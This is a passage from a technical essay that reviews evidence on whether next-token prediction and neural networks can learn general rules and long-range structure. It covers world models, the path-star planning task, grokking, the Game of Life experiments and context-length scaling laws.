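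LeCun's alternative is a world model that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the state that would follow. A system with such a model can try out several courses of action internally before choosing one. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun says he doesn't want the model to predict raw observations, because nobody knows how to spread probability usefully over every possible next frame of a video, as a language model does over a finite vocabulary. He gives an example in Gamble, *AI for the Real World*, an interview in a newsletter linked to an investor in AMI Labs. Anyone can predict that a pen balanced on a hand will fall when released, but not in which direction.

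LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) therefore uses one network to turn each observation into a more abstract representation and another to predict the next representation from the current one. The loss compares the predicted and actual representations, so the system can discard whatever it cannot predict. The main difficulty is that it can discard everything. If the first network produces the same output for every observation, the prediction is always perfect but useless, so the training has to include something to prevent this.

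This is a good argument against predicting video pixel by pixel. It is much weaker against predicting text, and LeCun told Manyika that predicting every detail is not too much of a problem in language. To rule out text prediction, he also has to claim that text leaves out too much of the world. In his 2024 slides, he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as a language model reads in training. In Gamble's later interview, he put the two amounts at about equal, because he assumed one byte per second for each optic nerve fibre instead of ten, and a larger body of text. Raw bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn, since one moment of vision looks much like the next.

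LeCun's favourite evidence, that a teenager can learn to drive in hours while no fully autonomous car exists, also bears more on robots than on the cognitive tasks that count towards general intelligence here. The charge that language models can't foresee the consequences of actions matters more, because plenty of purely mental work requires that ability. In *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) tested this with FLUX, a game whose rules they wrote in ordinary language. They turned the rules into a simulator and trained agents in it by reinforcement learning. Those agents won about 79% of their games, while the language models won 11%. However, the agents had practised the game with direct access to its state, while the language models worked from text, so the gap can't be attributed to the training objective alone.

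In *From Tokens to States*, Dubois (2026) replies that a language model is already a restricted kind of world model. Its state is the text so far, its only action is to add a token, and the next state is the old text with that token on the end. This is formally correct but establishes very little, because a program that added tokens at random would also fit the definition. Dubois's better evidence is that networks trained only on lists of moves in a board game learn to represent the position on the board. He argues that LeCun confuses the tokens, which are the model's interface, with the representation inside it.

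Dubois also places the two approaches on a scale. A network can learn to predict the next token, several tokens, a summary of the text to come, its own next internal state, or, at LeCun's end, the state of the world after an action. Only the last of these can't be learned from ordinary text. It needs records that pair an observation with an action and its result, and Dubois estimates about a billion such samples exist, compared with ten trillion tokens of text. He agrees with LeCun that current language models can't plan with a full world model, and differs mainly in expecting gradual progress toward that ability.

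### A task in which the answer gives itself away

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue instead that a network trained on next-token prediction may not even learn to predict the next token. They designed a simple planning task to show this. The network gets a star-shaped graph, with several arms running outwards from a central node, and has to write out the path from the centre to a given goal.

A star with two arms can be written as a shuffled list of links: 3→9, 7→6, 1→8, 9→4, 6→1, 7→3. The start is 7 and the goal is 8, so the answer is 7, 6, 1, 8. Anyone can find it by working backwards from 8, which comes after 1, which comes after 6, which comes after 7.

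Under teacher forcing, the network is given the correct 6 when it has to predict 1, so it only needs to find the link that begins with 6. To predict 8, it finds the link that begins with 1. Neither step requires knowing where the arm leads. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer. The shortcut can supply every token except the first step out of the centre, where the network has to choose between 3 and 6.

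Networks learn the shortcut quickly, and after that the later tokens provide no further training signal. The network then has to learn everything else from the first step. Getting that step right takes a chain of look-ups back from the goal, and one faulty link makes the chain lead somewhere arbitrary, so a network that is nearly right does no better than one that is guessing. With ten candidate operations for each of five steps, there would be 100,000 combinations, and the loss would not show which ones were close. If the network had needed to work out the later nodes for itself, it would have learned one link of the chain from each.

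Bachmann and Nagarajan used 200,000 training graphs, with nodes numbered from 0 to 99, to train a small transformer from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which carries forward a running summary instead of using attention. All of them fitted their training graphs perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they found the right path about as often as random guessing would (50% of the time with two arms and 20% with five). When given a random first step, the networks nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not the goal was there. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes the result as a cascade of errors, but in this task the failure comes from a single error at the start.

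A network that guesses among five arms has a loss of 2.3 bits on the first step of a new graph, while a network that had solved the task would have a loss of zero. So the objective favours the solution, but training doesn't find it. This result counts against the learnability claim but not against the ideal-predictor claim.

Two changes to the training helped. In teacherless training, the experimenters replaced the correct earlier nodes with a meaningless placeholder, so the network had to produce the whole path from the graph alone. This was usually too hard for the networks to learn, but on some of the easier graphs they learned it and succeeded on new ones. They got the later nodes right first, which suggests that they had learned to work backwards. In the other change, the experimenters trained the network to write the path in reverse, from the goal to the centre, and even networks trained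 from scratch could then solve the task.

The reversed version still uses next-token prediction with teacher forcing, but it reorders the text so that every step follows from the text before it. The failure therefore seems to require text that states a conclusion before the work that led to it, with nothing in between to learn from. Some human writing does this. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that a novelist may have to decide a character's past before writing the opening conflict that depends on it, and that a model trained on the finished novels might learn to resolve plots without learning to set them up. They haven't tested this. Textbooks, worked solutions and arguments in online forums give much more of the reasoning in order.

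The original networks had failed even on stars with two short arms, but Arvid Frydenlund's *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) found variants of the task that networks can learn under teacher forcing. It traced part of the difficulty to how the graph is written down. His follow-up, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), presents several ways for GPT-style transformers to solve the task. He blames the difficulty on excess supervision, because the network is given the correct earlier nodes during training, and on the task's extreme simplicity. A star offers only one real choice, so the network has no easier sub-problem to learn first. If he is right, more complex problems may be easier to learn than this one, and the star is a poor guide to how often the failure occurs in ordinary text.

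Developers have adopted a milder remedy called multi-token prediction, in which the network has several outputs at each position and predicts, say, the next four tokens at once. At the centre of the star, it would have to predict 6, 1 and 8 together, so it could no longer use the 6 to find the 1. Dubois reports that the method raised scores on a set of short programming problems by 15% and that the developer DeepSeek used it in its V3 model. It needs no new data and few additions to the network. A critic can fairly cite this as evidence that predicting a single token isn't the best objective, but not as evidence against learning by predicting text.

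### Whether models prepare for later tokens

Training a transformer also adjusts its computation at each token to help predict every later token that uses it, not only the next one. When the network predicts token 50, it uses keys and values that it computed at token 10, so training to reduce the loss at token 50 also changes the computation at token 10.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, asked how much difference this pressure makes. A network might compute something at one position that is useful only at later ones, which they call pre-caching. Or the information that best predicts the next token might also be what later positions need, which they call "breadcrumbs". To tell these apart, they trained some networks myopically, blocking the training signal from later tokens to earlier positions. They found clear pre-caching on an artificial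 task that rewarded preparation. On ordinary language, their small models lost little from myopic training, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation, but pre-caching increased with model size.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) has a more vivid example from a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave it the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Before it wrote any of the second line, the model already had internal activity corresponding to "rabbit" and "habit", which both rhyme with "grab it". It normally ended the line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" activity, it wrote a different line ending in "habit", and when they inserted the representation of "green", it wrote one that led up to "green". Changing the planned word also changed the words before it, so the activity was evidently helping to steer the line.

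This refutes the claim that a token-by-token model can't look ahead. It is less clear what pretraining contributes, because Claude 3.5 Haiku had also had further training and the example covers only a short line of verse. Dubois cites related work by Dong and colleagues in which a model's internal state after reading a prompt already encoded general features of the whole response. That could be a plan, or only a representation of the kind of answer the prompt calls for.

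LeCun sets a higher standard for planning, which he defines as a search that compares the consequences of several possible actions. He told Gamble that a language model only produces an answer, token by token, and called chain of thought a very inefficient way to make such a system approach reasoning. However, cheaper computing can make an inefficient method good enough. LeCun also accepts that some systems search by generating many candidate answers and having a second network pick the best, though he does not count these as pure language models. Whether that search counts as a success for prediction "alone" depends on how the second network was trained.

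### Goals and consequences

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, objects to the idea of learning intelligence from text. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models learn to predict what a person would say, whereas an intelligent agent needs to predict what would happen. He doesn't consider next-token prediction a real goal, because the prediction has no effect on the world. An agent that acts can learn whether its action worked, but a language model's training data only records which word a human wrote, not whether it was the right one to write. Patel suggested that imitating people might at least give a model a good starting point for later learning from experience. Sutton wasn't persuaded, because he doesn't think a system with no standard of right and wrong has any knowledge to start from.

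Sutton is right that the loss rewards agreement with the text and not truth. A model trained on a thousand pages that repeat a popular mistake will learn to repeat it. But text also contains many records of what happened after somebody did something, including laboratory reports, repair manuals, chess games and long exchanges about why a program crashed. These records give the model second-hand evidence about consequences, because their endings often depend on how the world responded, and a model that predicts those endings badly gets a higher loss.

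The harder problem is that the model doesn't choose the experiments. Alaswad and colleagues describe this as the difference between seeing and doing. A falling barometer is a good sign of a coming storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. A system that only observes barometers and weather might not learn this, while one that can push the needle would learn it at once. A system that reads text can also learn it from the many people who have written down how barometers work. This helps a lot with familiar subjects, but when nobody has tried something, somebody has to run the experiment. A base model can propose one but can't learn from the result by changing its parameters. Alaswad and colleagues concede that a world model trained only by watching can pick up false causes too.

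Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) argue in *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go* that most text is "passive", meaning that it gives the results of people's thinking without the thinking. A model that reads 5+3=8 and 2+1=3 can lower its loss by learning where the equals sign goes, without learning to add. They suspect that pretraining on such text leaves a model in a local minimum, where small adjustments can't improve it even though much better solutions exist, and that later reinforcement learning can't easily get it out. They would rather use reinforcement learning from the start.

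Han and colleagues use the game of Go as their model. DeepMind's AlphaGo began by imitating human games and then improved by reinforcement learning. Its successor AlphaZero, which learned only by playing itself, was stronger. The two systems also differed in other ways, so Han and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on a small 9×9 board. An agent trained from scratch by reinforcement learning won every game against one that had only imitated top players. It won 66% or 92% of games against agents trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, depending on the strength of a penalty that kept those agents close to the style they had imitated.

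The agent trained with the stronger penalty played worse, which suggests that the penalty caused much of the harm. Han and colleagues acknowledge that without it, and with unlimited training, both kinds of agent could reach the same best strategy. But they argue that developers of language models can't simply drop the penalty, because the model may then drift into gibberish that scores well. That is a fair practical point, but it concerns how people do reinforcement learning after pretraining and doesn't show that the pretraining itself trapped the model.

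Their experiment with a language model has a similar weakness. The model had to pick which of several vectors was at right angles to a given one. Qwen 1.5B, a small pretrained model, got 89% of the test questions right before any further training and 93% after reinforcement learning alone. When the researchers first trained it on questions paired with bare answers and then applied reinforcement learning, it got every training question right but only 80% of the test questions, apparently because it had stopped working through the steps. This is decent evidence against drilling a model on bare answers. But the model that did best had also begun with ordinary pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened without it.

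Han and colleagues also tested whether models could apply simple programming skills in two obscure languages, given the rules and examples in the prompt. Accuracy averaged about 12% in one and 29% in the other. OpenAI's o1, which was trained with extensive reinforcement learning, did far better than the other models in the first language but scored only 1% on sorting five items. The results show how narrow the skills of 2024 models could be, but they don't establish the limits of the method.

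Han and colleagues acknowledge the biggest obstacle to the alternative, which is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that already occurs now and then. With a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, an untrained network would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁶ attempts, so it would almost never have a success to learn from. They propose starting with artificial puzzles that use very few symbols, and moving to natural language once the network has learned to reason. Nobody yet knows whether reasoning learned that way would carry over. One of their main reasons for thinking it might is that pretraining on code seems to help models with other tasks, but that pretraining is itself next-token prediction.

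## The case that neural networks favour local structure

If the problem lies in neural networks themselves, a better training objective would achieve little. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, a LessWrong forum post from around the start of 2022, makes that case against simply enlarging models like GPT-3. Its author, who works on AI for medical imaging, argued that neural networks rely mainly on interpolation and so have trouble finding rules that hold beyond their training examples. For example, Galileo noticed that a pendulum's period depends on its length and not on the mass attached to it, a rule that also applies to pendulums not yet built. The author doubted that a larger GPT could read about pendulums, arrive at such a rule and apply it consistently.

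### Fitting a curve without finding its rule

The author's favourite illustration is a network fitted to points on the curve y = x². The network predicts well among the points and badly outside their range, and the author claims that no amount of data or parameters would make it learn the rule. The picture comes from a neuroscience paper, *Direct-fit to nature* (Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, 2020), where the parabola is only a schematic drawing. Hasson and colleagues instead trained a network on a sine wave, using 10,000 points with x between −5 and 5, and tested it from −15 to 15. Its predictions followed the curve closely within the training range, including at new points, and failed outside it. They also trained a recurrent network to continue waves of 2.5 to 4.5 cycles per second. It could continue waves at new frequencies within that range, but not at 1, 2, 5 or 6 cycles per second.

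A ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, the most common kind, cannot follow the parabola y = x² indefinitely. Each unit computes max(0, wx + b), which is flat on one side of a bend and a straight slope on the other. Combining such units gives a graph made of finitely many straight pieces. Beyond the last bend the graph is a single straight line, and x² eventually outgrows any straight line. If a network matched the parabola perfectly from −5 to 5 and then continued at the slope it had reached, it would predict 125 at x = 15, where the right answer is 225.

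The last bend could in principle lie far outside the training range, but nothing in the training data would put bends in the right places there. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proved that an idealised, very wide two-layer ReLU network approaches a straight line in every direction from the origin.

The post is right about ReLU networks, but not about all networks. A unit that computes w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² can represent the parabola exactly, with w₂ = 1 and w₀ = w₁ = 0, and would then be correct at any distance from the training data. The same unit would be no use for extending the sine wave. Extrapolation depends on whether the network's inductive bias suits the rule, as we would expect from the counting argument about unseen cases.

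Hasson and colleagues drew a lesson nearly opposite to the post's. They retrained their first network on 30,000 points across the wider range, using an arbitrary curve that no simple formula describes, and it predicted new points well throughout. They argue that with enough data, most cases that matter fall inside the training range, and interpolation becomes a powerful way to generalise. Their example is a face-recognition network trained on 200 million images of 8 million people, which also recognises people who weren't in the training set. They think brains work in much the same way, but accept that current models fall short on some high-level cognitive tasks.

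The "range" of a language model's training data is also hard to define. One commenter under the post pointed out that networks see far too few examples to fill the space of possible inputs, so they can't literally be interpolating there. They may interpolate in a learned internal space, but it isn't clear that this limits them much. A language model also reads "15" as one or two tokens, not as a point further along a line, and a method for multiplying digits works as well on 15 as on 5. The nearest equivalent to leaving the range is probably a problem longer than any in training. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, accepts that transformers fail to generalise across lengths, but attributes this to how they encode position, not to an inability to compute.

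### The Game of Life

The post also uses an argument from the statistician Leo Breiman, who trained many decision trees that were equally accurate but worked quite differently inside. Infinitely many functions fit any set of data, so the author thinks training is very unlikely to find the one that generated it. A commenter replied that infinitely many functions also fit the training data and fail on everything else, and that trained networks reliably avoid those, so they must have a useful inductive bias. Others credited regularisation, which includes penalties on large weights that push a network towards simpler solutions. The author conceded that the post's remarks on this had been sloppy.

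The experimental evidence in the post comes from Conway's Game of Life, in which a cell's next state depends only on itself and its eight neighbours. With two live neighbours it stays as it is, with three it becomes live, and otherwise it dies or stays dead. Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter to every patch of a grid. They worked out by hand 25 weights that make such a network follow the rule perfectly. They then trained 64 networks of the same design from random starting weights, each on a million boards, and only three learned the rule. When the task was to predict two steps ahead, no network of the minimum size needed for the task learned it.

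Larger networks did much better. More than half succeeded at predicting one step when they were three times as wide as necessary, and two steps when they were four times as wide. Predicting three or more steps at once was still unreliable at 24 times the necessary width, the widest Springer and Kenyon tried. They suggest that training doesn't search very widely, and that a network succeeds when some part of it happens to start near a solution. In one network that had succeeded, reversing the sign of a single starting weight made training fail about 20% of the time. If Springer and Kenyon are right, a bigger network has more chances of a lucky start, which is an argument for scaling.

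The experiment also has little to do with a preference for local structure. The exact rule that the networks failed to find, the Life rule, is entirely local, and a convolutional network reads the same patches that the rule uses.

Ahmed and Davis (2026), in *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, traced much of the difficulty to the ReLU units. A live cell survives with two or three live neighbours and dies with fewer or more, so a graph of survival against neighbour count has a bump. A ReLU unit slopes only one way, so a network has to balance several of them precisely to produce that bump, whereas a quadratic already has one. None of 16 minimal networks with ReLU units learned to predict one step, but all 128 with quadratic units did, with only 34 parameters each. A small change to the inductive bias thus achieved what had otherwise taken a much larger network.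 The training method may matter less, since *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (2024), which also failed to train minimal networks on three or more steps, mentions similar behaviour with genetic algorithms, though it gives no figures.

Transformers have since learned Life well. In *LifeGPT*, Berkovich and Buehler (2024) trained a GPT-style model on it. According to *The Geometry of Logic* (2026), this model learned from 10,000 random boards of 32×32 cells and then predicted the next state of 109 out of 110 new boards without error. *The Geometry of Logic* also trained a transformer on only ten examples, plus shifted, rotated and reflected copies. This transformer got 81% of new 6×6 boards completely right, but only 69% of those with fewer adjacent live cells than any board in training.

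These successes don't refute the interpolation argument, because a 3×3 patch has only 512 possible states. Ten thousand boards contain all of them many times, so a model could predict perfectly by learning which patches lead to a live cell. A better test would use a rule the model wasn't trained on.

*Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (Guo and Liu, 2026) reports such a test. Guo and Liu took all 262,144 rules in which a cell's next state depends on its own state and its number of live neighbours, then trained models on half of the rules and tested them on the other half. Each model had to infer the rule from eight successive 8×8 boards and predict the next eight. A prediction counted as correct only if all 512 cells were right.

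The standard convolutional network got 96.3% of the cells right but 18.9% of the full predictions. A model based on LifeGPT got 99.8% of the cells and 64.2% of the full predictions. Even at 99.9% accuracy per cell, independent errors would make two in five full predictions wrong. The standard transformers got between 25.8% and 85.6% of the full predictions right, and the two largest did worse than the second smallest.

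The transformers did nearly as well on unfamiliar rules as on familiar ones, so those that succeeded were inferring the rule, not recalling it. Critics can still reasonably cite these results as networks getting surface patterns right and missing the rule. Inferring a rule requires matching each cell's surroundings with what happened to it in the next frame, and the standard models often failed to learn this. When Guo and Liu added to each token the 3×3 neighbourhood from the previous frame, the weakest transformer's score rose from 25.8% to 99.9%. They conclude that built-in structure makes a network more reliable but doesn't give it a new capability. That seems right, although a system that has to follow a rule for many steps needs to be reliable.

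### When locality is built in

Some networks are local by design. In a single convolutional layer with 3×3 filters, the output at each cell depends only on that cell and its immediate neighbours. A second layer widens this region to 5×5 cells and a fourth to 9×9, so in a deep enough network each output can depend on the whole grid.

*An Analytic Theory of Creativity in Convolutional Diffusion Models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) analyses how a local design affects the output of diffusion models, which generate images by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps. A diffusion model that minimised its loss perfectly on a finite set of images could only reproduce those images, yet real ones produce new images. Kamb and Ganguli attribute this to two restrictions. A convolutional network removes noise from each pixel using only the patch around it, and because it uses the same weights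 everywhere, it has little information about where in the image that patch is. It therefore moves each patch towards similar patches from anywhere in any training image. Neighbouring patches overlap and have to agree, but distant ones don't, so the model can assemble a new image from pieces of the training images.

They turned this account into a formula that needs no training, and it closely predicted the individual images that trained convolutional models produced from the same noise. It also explains the well-known fault of drawing a jacket with three sleeves. Each stretch of sleeve can look right, but no patch is large enough to show how many sleeves there are. The same restriction also stopped the models from merely copying their training images, so a local bias can produce both errors and novelty, at least in pictures. The formula was noticeably less accurate for models that also had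 attention layers, which seem to make the whole image more coherent.

Attention doesn't limit a network to local structure, but *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that networks can behave locally even when nothing in their design requires it. The paper studies why image generators write signs with well-formed letters that don't spell words. In one test, every training image showed four handwritten digits, and the top two had the same sum as the bottom two. A mainly convolutional network with some attention learned to draw digits, but only 20.6% of its images obeyed the rule. A transformer reached about 90%, almost entirely by reproducing combinations from its training set. Fewer than 0.5% of either network's images showed a valid combination that wasn't in the training set.

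Lu and colleagues also measured how much a generated digit depended on its own corner of the image. For the convolutional network, that corner accounted for more than three quarters of the influence throughout training. The transformer started out similar, and its accuracy rose only when this share fell. The bias appeared in every kind of network they tried, so they attribute it to training rather than architecture.

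Their explanation concerns how many inputs matter, not how far apart they are. In another test, each image showed a row of 16 brackets with an even number of each kind. Any 15 of the brackets look like independent coin tosses, so the rule can be detected only from all 16 together. A network can therefore improve quickly by learning what each symbol looks like, but at first it gains nothing from relating the symbols to each other. For a small two-layer network, Lu and colleagues proved that early training favours treating the symbols separately, and that the pressure to relate them vanishes as the network approaches that state. In the bracket test, the network continued to obey the rule only about half the time, no better than chance.

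This is the best evidence in this section for a learned bias towards local structure, but it comes from fairly small image models that denoise all the symbols at once. A language model instead predicts one symbol at a time. The first 15 brackets determine the sixteenth, so a model that has learned the rule lowers its loss on that token by a full bit. Training may still fail to find the rule, as it did with the star-shaped graphs.

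Transformers can also have too little locality. Guo and Liu trained a small transformer on Life alone, with each board written out row by row. When they encoded only each token's position in this sequence, the model got 39.1% of its eight-board predictions completely right. Nearly all its errors were at the edges, where the board wraps round and a neighbouring cell is no longer the usual number of tokens away. When they encoded row and column separately, with no additional parameters, it got 100%.

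### Networks that find the exact rule

The post acknowledges one important exception to its argument, called grokking. In *Grokking*, Power and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of a table of arithmetic results and tested them on the rest. In the best-known case, the network reached almost perfect accuracy on the training half within about a thousand steps, while its accuracy on the other half stayed low. After nearly a million steps, it got almost all of that half right too. According to the post, grokking would be rare because the network must be able to carry out the exact method easily and training must find that method. The post also says that the grokking results don't include division, but the best-known case is division, in arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after dividing by 97.

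Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. Its task was to add two numbers, a and b, and keep the remainder after dividing by 113. This is like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after nine is two. The network represented each number as an angle, using its sine and cosine, and combined the angles with a standard identity:

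cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Here w is a whole number of turns divided by 113. The network then gave each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. For any one value of w, some wrong answers scored nearly as high, so the network added the scores for several values of w. Only the correct answer scored high on all of them.

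The network changed more gradually than its accuracy did. It first memorised its training examples, then gradually built the general method alongside them. Accuracy on new sums jumped late, as the penalty on large weights removed what the network had memorised. This fits the commenters' point about regularisation and is a clear counterexample to the claim that neural networks can only interpolate between nearby examples. However, the problem was small and tidy, and the network trained on the same examples thousands of times, whereas a language model typically trains on a given passage once or a few times.

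Gray notes that a sceptic could still call the clock method smooth interpolation, so he chose a problem on which interpolation gives the wrong answer. In his main experiment, each cell in a row becomes 1 if an odd number of the three cells centred on it are 1, and 0 otherwise. Changing any one of the three reverses the result, so 111 gives 1 while its nearest neighbours, 110, 101 and 011, all give 0. If 111 is missing from the training data, a method that predicts from similar patterns will answer 0. Gray proves this for several standard methods, and they scored 0% on the missing pattern.

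He trained two-layer transformers on this rule without scoring their answers for one of the eight patterns. The networks could learn that answer only indirectly, because a wrong answer there led to wrong predictions in later rows, which he did score. Some of the networks recovered the missing answer, and the two he examined in detail had learned the exact rule. With short training, only 8 of 80 runs succeeded. With longer training on the patterns that had failed at first, 47 of 60 did. On a more complicated rule that left more patterns visible, all ten runs succeeded.

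The networks had to predict four rows in succession, and training adjusted them through the whole chain. When Gray trained them to predict a single row from the correct previous one, which is closer to teacher forcing, none recovered the missing answers. A single row contains no information about what is missing, so this failure isn't evidence of a local bias. Gray also used ordinary next-token training to teach a transformer to identify and apply pairs of operations on whole numbers. It did better than the similarity methods on pairs he had left out, though it had seen each operation in other pairs. Its accuracy roughly halved when he removed the intermediate steps from the training text.

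### From GPT-3 to o1 on science questions

The post's most concrete evidence about language models was GPT-3's performance on physics questions. It scored 35% on multiple-choice questions about basic concepts, where guessing would give 25%, and barely beat chance on college-level ones. The author took this as a sign that the model couldn't apply a few general principles to many different situations, and suggested that the equations were probably in its training data but made up too small a part of it to influence the model much.

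Later models did much better on harder questions. *GPQA* (Rein et al., 2023) collected graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, each with four possible answers and designed to be hard to answer by searching the web. In 2024, OpenAI reported that its model o1 got about 78% right on a selected subset, GPQA Diamond, where guessing would again give 25%. A model that only blended the answers to similar questions would probably not do so well. It might if any two questions that share a principle count as similar, but then interpolation is not much of a limit.

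o1 is a neural network, so its score counts against the idea that a bias towards local structure prevents such networks from applying general principles, although some of the questions may test specialised knowledge more than reasoning. The score is much weaker evidence about what next-token prediction alone can achieve, because o1 was also trained with reinforcement learning and reasoned at length before answering. GPT-3 had only been pretrained and chose its answers without writing out any working.

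## Whether more data teaches a model longer-range structure

A language model's preference for nearby tokens could permanently keep it from using distant context, however much text it trains on, or it could just mean that the model learns to use nearby context first and distant context later. Researchers can test which is true by measuring how much each extra stretch of context improves the model's predictions, and how that improvement changes during training.

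### How far back context still helps

Shannon's guessing game suggested that English becomes hardly any more predictable after a reader has seen about 100 letters. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026) repeated the game using language models in place of human readers, and much longer passages. They used three published models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters (OLMo 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3) and trained a fourth. The texts included C4 (a large collection of filtered web pages), Wikipedia, BBC news, stories and poems. For each context length, they calculated the average loss on the next token and converted it to bits per character.

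On the web pages, the loss was still falling at about 10,000 characters of context, or roughly 2,000 tokens, with no sign of levelling off. The three published models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters. The fourth, trained on at most a hundredth as much data, did somewhat worse but showed the same pattern. The loss also kept falling on Wikipedia, while on poems it seemed to reach a plateau. The decline may be partly due to position, because tokens with a long context come later in a document, where the writing may be more repetitive. But the researchers cut long Wikipedia articles into several passages and still saw the decline, so position probably doesn't explain all of it.

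About half of the improvement came from tokens in general becoming slightly easier to predict. The other half came from a growing minority of tokens that the model could predict with near certainty. Scheibner and colleagues don't identify these tokens. Some may just repeat a name or phrase from earlier in the document, which a model could predict from distant context without understanding the text.

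The best evidence about the order of learning comes from the model they trained themselves. Its loss soon came close to its final value with short contexts but fell much more slowly with long ones. The effect was small, but we would expect it if the model learned nearby structure before distant structure. A fixed limit at short range would have stopped the long-context improvement early on. This was only one model, with a maximum context of 2,048 tokens, so we can't tell whether the same learning would continue to the length of a book.

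### What a shared topic can explain

Distant text can improve predictions even if the model doesn't follow an argument. After a few pages, a model can identify the text as, say, an American legal contract, which makes every later word a little easier to predict. Scheibner and colleagues consider a similar explanation, in which each part of a document depends on a shared hidden variable. Earlier text then helps only by revealing that variable, and the loss should level off once the model has identified it. They saw no plateau on the web pages, so they argue that this explanation would work only if text on a known topic were extremely predictable, at under half a bit per character.

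De Giuli (2026), in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, found that a related explanation fits the measurements fairly well. He supposes that each document switches some rules of a common grammar on or off, and that a reader learns a rule's setting when the document first uses that rule. New rules turn up less and less often, as new words do in a long book. The reader's uncertainty about the settings therefore shrinks slowly over thousands of tokens, and so does the loss it adds.

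De Giuli copied the curves from Scheibner and colleagues' charts and fitted them with a formula that has three adjustable numbers, correcting some fits by hand. For OLMo on web pages, his fitted curve levels off at 0.72 bits per character, well above the half bit that Scheibner and colleagues thought necessary. The fit was worse for Llama and Qwen, whose loss kept falling over the last fivefold increase in context, where his fitted curves were nearly flat.

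The falling loss therefore shows that models use text from several pages back, but not that they can connect a clue on one page with a conclusion on another. The same caution applies to correlations in the text itself. Scheibner and colleagues also measured mutual information, or how much one character reveals about another, at different distances. On the web pages, it fell roughly as distance to the power −0.12, so characters ten times as far apart still had about three quarters as much mutual information. The researchers point out that correlations can extend further than direct dependence. Two characters thousands of places apart may be related only because they belong to the same sort of document.

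### Why nearby structure comes first

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) explains how the range of context a model can use might grow with its training data. Patterns in text generally get weaker with distance, and weaker patterns take more text to distinguish from coincidence. Suppose "umbrella" appears exactly 20 tokens after "rain" slightly more often than chance would predict. In a small body of text, nobody could tell whether this excess was real or luck, but in a large enough one it would be detectable.

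They measure the strength of the correlation between tokens n places apart by comparing how often each pair occurs with how often it would occur by chance. They assume that this strength falls as a power of the distance, while the random error in estimating it falls with the square root of the number of training tokens, P:

correlation at distance n ∝ n^(−β)

sampling noise ∝ P^(−1/2)

The model can start to use tokens at distance n only when the correlation is larger than the noise. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the usable horizon, the furthest distance at which tokens help:

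usable horizon ∝ P^(1/(2β))

This derivation does not assume that the network prefers nearby tokens. Even a learner that treated every distance alike would pick up nearby patterns first, because they are stronger and take less data to detect. So the order that Scheibner and colleagues observed might come from the text rather than a bias in the network.

The next step connects the horizon to the loss. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that, as the context grows, conditional entropy approaches its floor as another power of distance. In this formula, H(n) is the conditional entropy given n earlier tokens, and H(∞) is the floor:

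H(n) − H(∞) ∝ n^(−γ)

If the model makes good use of everything within its horizon, its loss is close to the conditional entropy at that distance. Putting the horizon in place of n gives

loss − H(∞) ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

The theory uses two properties of the text to predict how fast the loss should fall as the training data grows, a relationship known as a scaling law.

### Testing the prediction

Cagnetta and colleagues tested this on short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (TinyStories) and on Wikipedia articles (WikiText). They obtained β by counting pairs of tokens. They couldn't get γ by counting because there are far too many possible contexts, so they estimated it from the losses of trained models at different context lengths. This estimate of γ therefore depends more on training than β does, though transformers of different designs and two other kinds of language model gave consistent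 results.

They then trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text and measured how fast the loss fell. The last two rows below follow from the formulas.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| β (how fast correlations weaken) | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| γ (how fast conditional entropy falls) | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
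| Exponent in trained models, from the first eight data points | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Data needed to double the horizon, 2^(2β) | 3.4 times | 3.7 times |
| Data needed to halve the excess loss | about 42 times | about 140 times |

The measured exponents fall within the predicted ranges. Including more data points for TinyStories lowered its exponent to between 0.149 and 0.175, at the bottom of its predicted range.

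A second test used a separate loss curve for each context length. Before rescaling, the curves were quite different, since a model needs more data to benefit from a longer context. Rescaling them using β and γ brought them all roughly onto a single curve, which supports the idea that more data mainly extends the horizon. One exception was a LLaMA-style model trained on TinyStories, whose curves lined up better with a β of 0.6 to 0.7 than with the measured 0.88.

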